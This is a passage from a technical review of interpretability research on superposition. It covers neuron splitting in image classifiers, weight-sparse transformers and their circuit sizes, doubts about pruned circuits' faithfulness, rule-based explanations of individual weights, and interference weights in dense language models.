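For most of the image tasks, Kong and colleagues trained small classifiers on the outputs of CLIP, a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of 512 numbers. On ImageNet-100, with 100 categories, random splitting raised accuracy from 38.5% to 60.3% for three neurons, from 81.6% to 84.7% for eight and from 88.6% to 89.2% for 16. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, a five-layer classifier's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 13.9% with six neurons per layer and from 46.9% to 47.0% with 16. Grouping inputs by the similarity of their weights worked about as well as random splitting in most of these tests. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping probably didn't recover the true features.

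The gain was larger with more categories, as one would expect if features compete for neurons. With ten neurons on CIFAR-100, another set of images in 100 categories, random splitting added 0.8 percentage points when the network had to distinguish 40 of the categories and 5.9 points with all 100. But ten neurons also confine the scores for 100 categories to a ten-dimensional space, and splitting the neurons relaxes this restriction whether or not it separates any features.

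Some of the largest gains arose because the dense network failed to train. When a convolutional network learned CIFAR-100 from raw images and passed 256 numbers to a four-neuron classifier, the dense version was 1.0% accurate, the same as guessing, while the randomly split version reached 27.0%. With 128 neurons, the dense version reached 59.7% and the split version 60.0%.

The parameter savings are moderate. On CIFAR-100 with CLIP, splitting each of a network's 32 neurons into four let it match a dense network with about 1.2 times as many weights. Splitting earlier in training gave higher final accuracy. Letting the network change its connections during training also helped, particularly when it had few neurons.

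### A control with overlapping inputs

Kong and colleagues also ran a version in which the sub-neurons of one neuron could share inputs. Each sub-neuron had as many connections as before, but they were chosen at random, independently of the other sub-neurons' connections. The width and the number of connections stayed the same, and the only change was that the groups no longer had to be disjoint. The results are for CIFAR-100 with CLIP, averaged over ten trials. The last column is calculated from these results.

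| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Disjoint inputs | Overlapping inputs | Share of the gain that remains with overlapping inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% | All |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 88% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 71.8% | 68% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% | None |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% | 78.1% | None |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% | None |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the gains come from disjoint inputs, which reduce collisions, and not from widening alone. The results for networks with 32 or more neurons fit this conclusion, since the version with overlapping inputs did worse than the dense network. But the gains in those networks were below one percentage point. In the narrow networks, where splitting helped most, nearly all of the improvement remained without disjoint inputs.

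Fewer collisions also can't easily explain why disjoint inputs work better. In both versions, each sub-neuron receives a random set of inputs of the same size, so its chance of covering any two given features and the expected number of collisions are the same. A more likely reason is that disjoint groups preserve what the dense network has learned. If two sub-neurons each draw half of the inputs independently, about a quarter of the original neuron's weights are lost and another quarter appear twice. With disjoint groups, every weight appears once before the final pruning.

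Another control tested whether random masking acts as regularisation, which makes a network less likely to memorise its training data. It drew a new random mask at every training step and used all the weights, scaled down, at test time. It did worse than the dense network at every width. With eight neurons, it scored 54.9% and the dense network scored 57.8%. Random masking during training therefore isn't enough to produce the gain.

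The version with overlapping inputs has a fixed random pattern of connections, like the networks of Golubeva and colleagues. In both sets of results, the gains from width shrink or disappear as networks get wider. Kong and colleagues call reduced collisions "a primary driver" of the gains in their abstract. Shi and colleagues report the findings in their survey but don't test that claim further. The kernel explanation and easier training remain possible alternatives.

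## Do weight-sparse language models fit the toy-model predictions?

The toy models suggest three predictions for a language model with a cap on its connections. At a fixed width, the cap should make the model less capable. Adding neurons while keeping the number of non-zero connections the same should recover some of that capability. Each neuron should also help represent fewer features. Gao and colleagues' experiments fit the first two predictions. Their evidence on the third is indirect, because they measured circuit size, not the number of features per neuron.

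### How training imposes sparsity

Their models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each entry is called a channel. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its results to it. MLP layers contain the kind of neurons discussed so far and process each position separately. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions to later ones.

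Training starts with all connections in place. After every update, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of weights kept shrinks steadily over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, which end with about one weight in a thousand. A removed connection can return if a later update makes it large enough. The final connections therefore depend on training, unlike those of a random mask, which are fixed in advance.

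OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim of training a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. Most of the models have 2,048 channels, so keeping one weight in a hundred would leave a neuron with about 20 inputs on average. One component, a dense table, is exempt from the limit on connections. It records how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow each other token, so the sparse weights don't have to. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries.

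### Capability, width and circuit size

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss, while holding every other neuron and channel at its average activation. They measured interpretability by the average number of connections in these circuits.

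Their results cover all three ways of comparing sparse and dense networks:

| Held fixed | Change | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights, including zeros | Fewer non-zero weights | Falls | Smaller |
| Non-zero weights | More neurons and channels | Rises | Smaller |
| Prediction loss | Sparse instead of dense | About the same | About 16 times smaller |

The first row matches the prediction for a fixed width. The second matches the prediction for a fixed number of connections and agrees with the gains Kong and colleagues found when they split neurons in image classifiers.

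A wider model could be more capable even if its features interfered as much as a narrower model's. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger model has more freedom in where to place its connections, and that these positions carry information. With ten times as many possible positions, each connection's position carries about 3.3 more bits.

The third row doesn't isolate the effect of the cap either. Sparsity reduces capability at a fixed size, so a dense model with the same loss is probably narrower. The sparse model then has more room for its features as well as fewer connections per neuron, and either could make its circuits smaller. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, and they have not yet scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

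### What smaller circuits say about superposition

Gao and colleagues infer that weight-sparse models have less superposition, but they don't measure it. They base this on the models' smaller circuits and on the many neurons and channels in those circuits that correspond to simple concepts. They expect less superposition because each neuron can read from or write to only a few channels, so the model is "discouraged from distributing concept representations across multiple residual channels" and from using more neurons than a concept needs.

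If a cap lowers fan-in and code length by the same factor, the number of features per neuron stays the same. Shorter codes make it harder for features to share neurons at a given tolerance for interference, but circuit size can't show whether features in these models share less for this reason.

Circuit size also depends on the choice of axes, so some of the reduction may come from removing polysemanticity caused only by rotation. The same applies to their observation that residual stream activations become more concentrated in a few channels as the weights become sparser.

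Some features in the circuits share a channel. To close a string, the model uses one channel that responds to any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The second channel resembles the toy code that stores two features with opposite signs on one neuron. The two features never interfere here, since a string can't open with both marks. One could also call them a single feature with two values. In another circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, the strength of one channel distinguishes positions outside a list, inside a simple list and inside a nested list.

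For more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several neurons or channels that are also used for other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition across small groups of units may be better for the model than none. That would fit the toy models, in which sharing neurons rarely helps when each feature is coded by one neuron but can help when each is coded by a few. They also suggest that much wider models might eliminate the remaining overlap.

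Both circuits leave many of their components' connections unexplained. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the nesting circuit have 283, while a simplified drawing of the circuit needs only four. The other connections could serve the same concept in other contexts, or different concepts.

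### Are the extracted circuits faithful?

A 2026 replication raised doubts about whether these circuits show what the models really do. It used weight-sparse models trained on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that they have smaller circuits than dense models. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models' circuits were smaller at a given loss. On the third, this was true of only two of the sparse models, and the difference was smaller.

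But the same pruning method also found circuits for a task that the model had no reason to learn. In the normal task, the model continues a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and about ten nodes (neurons or channels) were enough. The nonsense version required "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Pruning found a circuit for this version that was correct more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, which is more than the normal task needed but still very few for a behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

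Some circuits also worked differently from the full model. In one, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. In others, nodes changed their meaning after pruning. For example, one node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned circuit.

The clearest test was whether the pruned circuits generalised to prompts unlike those used for pruning. Each pruning prompt contained one male and one female name, and the correct pronoun matched the first. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. When both names have the same gender, the second strategy gives the wrong answer. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave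 it a probability near zero. These circuits used a shortcut that the full model can't have been relying on.

Pruning can go wrong partly because transformers rescale their activations. If a circuit keeps only a few of the nodes that push towards the correct answer, rescaling can amplify their small contribution. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model led to much larger circuits but didn't consistently improve generalisation.

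The replication removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages in the original. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but the replication's author acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful ones. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) cite the replication in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) as a caution against judging circuits only by their size and loss.

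Gao and colleagues had conceded part of this criticism in their paper, writing that their circuits fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with their values on other inputs instead of with averages. But they also showed that removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely harms its performance on the task. This shows that the nodes matter, but not that they play the same role in the full model as in the circuit.

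Their predictions about new inputs are better evidence. The nesting circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so it should fail on long lists, which dilute the average. The unpruned model failed in this way. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list also caused errors. For this circuit, the explanation therefore also holds in the unpruned model.

The replication's criticism applies to pruning, not weight-sparse training. It doesn't show that sparse models have as much superposition as dense ones. But it weakens the inference from small circuits to less superposition, because pruning can produce a small circuit that the full model doesn't use.

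### Explaining individual weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying individual weights across the whole range of text the model was trained on. They sampled non-zero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse and two dense models. For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then looked at these places and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a possible rule for when the weight matters.

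To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a good rule, this had to recover at least 75% of the loss caused by removing the weight, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. A good rule also had to apply to at most half of all positions, since a rule that always applies would explain nothing. They then tested the best rule for each weight on new text.

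| Model | Weights explained, one new sample of text | Weights explained reliably, ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense model Pythia-70m, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The middle column matches the ranges in the conference abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The stricter last column is more informative, because many of the dense models' successes depended on which text the researchers happened to use. (The abstract of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's paper gives yet another range for the sparse models, 12–31%.)

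The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and differ mainly in whether training capped their weights. At the same width, the cap raised the share of reliably explained weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

Part of the gap may exist because a model with few weights has to rely more on each one, so removing a weight has a larger and more easily measured effect. That would have little to do with superposition. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models were also ahead among weights with effects of similar size, although dense models had so few weights with large effects that there were hardly any to compare at the largest sizes.

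A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't show how many features its neuron serves. In the sparse code model, one neuron responds mainly to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The method found a separate rule for each weight, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. This neuron serves one feature or several, depending on how finely one divides features. Most non-zero weights in the sparse models have no reliable explanation, although the rules could only describe nearby tokens and would miss weights that depend on broader meaning.

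### Interference weights in dense models

If sparse models work with so few connections, perhaps many connections in dense models are useless. Whether this is so depends on whether one counts the model's weights or the effective connections between its features. In a transformer, a feature writes to the residual stream along one direction, and a later component reads from it along another. The dot product of the two directions is the virtual weight between them. With thousands of features and only a few hundred channels, most pairs have a non-zero virtual weight, even if the connection serves no purpose.

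Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these unwanted connections interference weights. They describe their results as very preliminary. They treat the toy autoencoder as a tiny circuit that should connect each feature only to itself, with the entries of WᵀW as its virtual weights. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the 100 virtual weights on the diagonal are useful and the other 9,900 are interference. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

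The useful weights stand out by their size in this simple model, but not in general. Olah and colleagues built a second model in which 128 features had to influence one another through 16 dimensions. The target circuit connected features only within eight separate groups, so at least 14,336 of the 16,384 virtual weights should have been zero. After training, some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so removing small weights would remove the wrong connections.

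Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a trained single-layer transformer language model with 256 channels and 2.9 million parameters. To make its MLP layer easier to interpret, they replaced it with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce a layer's output using few active features at a time. They also added a correction for the remaining error. The resulting model had 331 million virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, features and outputs.

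For example, the largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output raises the probability of "utions" as the next token, which would make "INutions". This combination never occurs in the training text, so whenever the weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. The weight remains after training because other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

The researchers then removed virtual weights in order, starting with those that affected the model's output least, and measured the change in prediction loss in nats. The complete model's loss is 3.38 nats per token on held-out text.

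| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Virtual weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.01 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.07 | 50 million |

Removing most of the virtual weights therefore does little harm. But the experiment removed weights that had little effect, whether helpful or harmful, and didn't test whether removing only the harmful ones would improve the model. The harmful weights seem to matter much less than the helpful ones. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones.

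These figures also don't show that the model could be trained without 70% of its own connections. Each virtual weight is a product of many ordinary weights, so removing one doesn't correspond to cutting any single connection. After 70% of the virtual weights are removed, 99 million remain, about 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers cut the virtual weights to roughly the number of original parameters, performance dropped badly. In this description of the model, each ordinary weight contributes to many useful virtual weights, and a network with a separate weight for each of those would have to be much larger.

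A better description of the circuits may exist. Transformer Circuits Thread notes that the same computation can look dense in one set of features and sparse in another, and that grouping tokens by language or part of speech might reduce the number of useful weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons in larger dense models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features. The size of a dense model's circuits therefore depends partly on how researchers look for them.

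Weight-sparse training is meant to prevent interference weights from forming. According to an online post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, it guarantees sparse interactions with no interference weights if one treats the neurons and channels as the features. This guarantee doesn't apply where a concept is still spread over several units that also represent other concepts, so unwanted connections between concepts can remain.

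### What the toy models leave out

The toy models differ from transformers in several ways that affect how strictly a cap limits them, starting with depth. Features that aren't combined in one layer can be combined in a later one, and Gao and colleagues' models usually have eight layers, each with an attention and an MLP part. A bound on what one layer can combine is therefore much looser for the whole network.

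Attention provides another way to combine features. The lower bound on fan-in for universal AND assumes that two features must meet at a shared neuron, but an attention head multiplies a number computed at one position by a number computed at another to determine how much information to copy. To track whether a variable is a set or a string, one of the sparse models first copies the variable's name to the position where its type appears. Later, another head matches the name and copies the type from that position. The two steps use only seven attention channels, which have 100 connections to the rest of the network.

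All layers also share the residual stream. A cap on each matrix limits how many connections one layer has to a channel, but every other layer can write to the same channel. In the nesting circuit, two attention layers write the same signal to one channel. Contributions from different paths can also cancel. Turner, Wu and Batson describe a feature that receives information about a token's position both directly and through attention. Each contribution looks important on its own, but their sum is nearly constant.

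Most of the toy models assume that features are active independently, which is not true in language. Olah and colleagues tested a case with two groups of 100 features that were never active together. Virtual weights between the groups varied more than those within a group and included very large negative values. These large negative weights are harmless as long as the two groups never appear on the same input, because a ReLU removes the negative readings. A language model may therefore fit more features onto a neuron with few connections than the theory for independent features allows, if those features rarely occur together. Features that often occur together would interfere more than the theory predicts.
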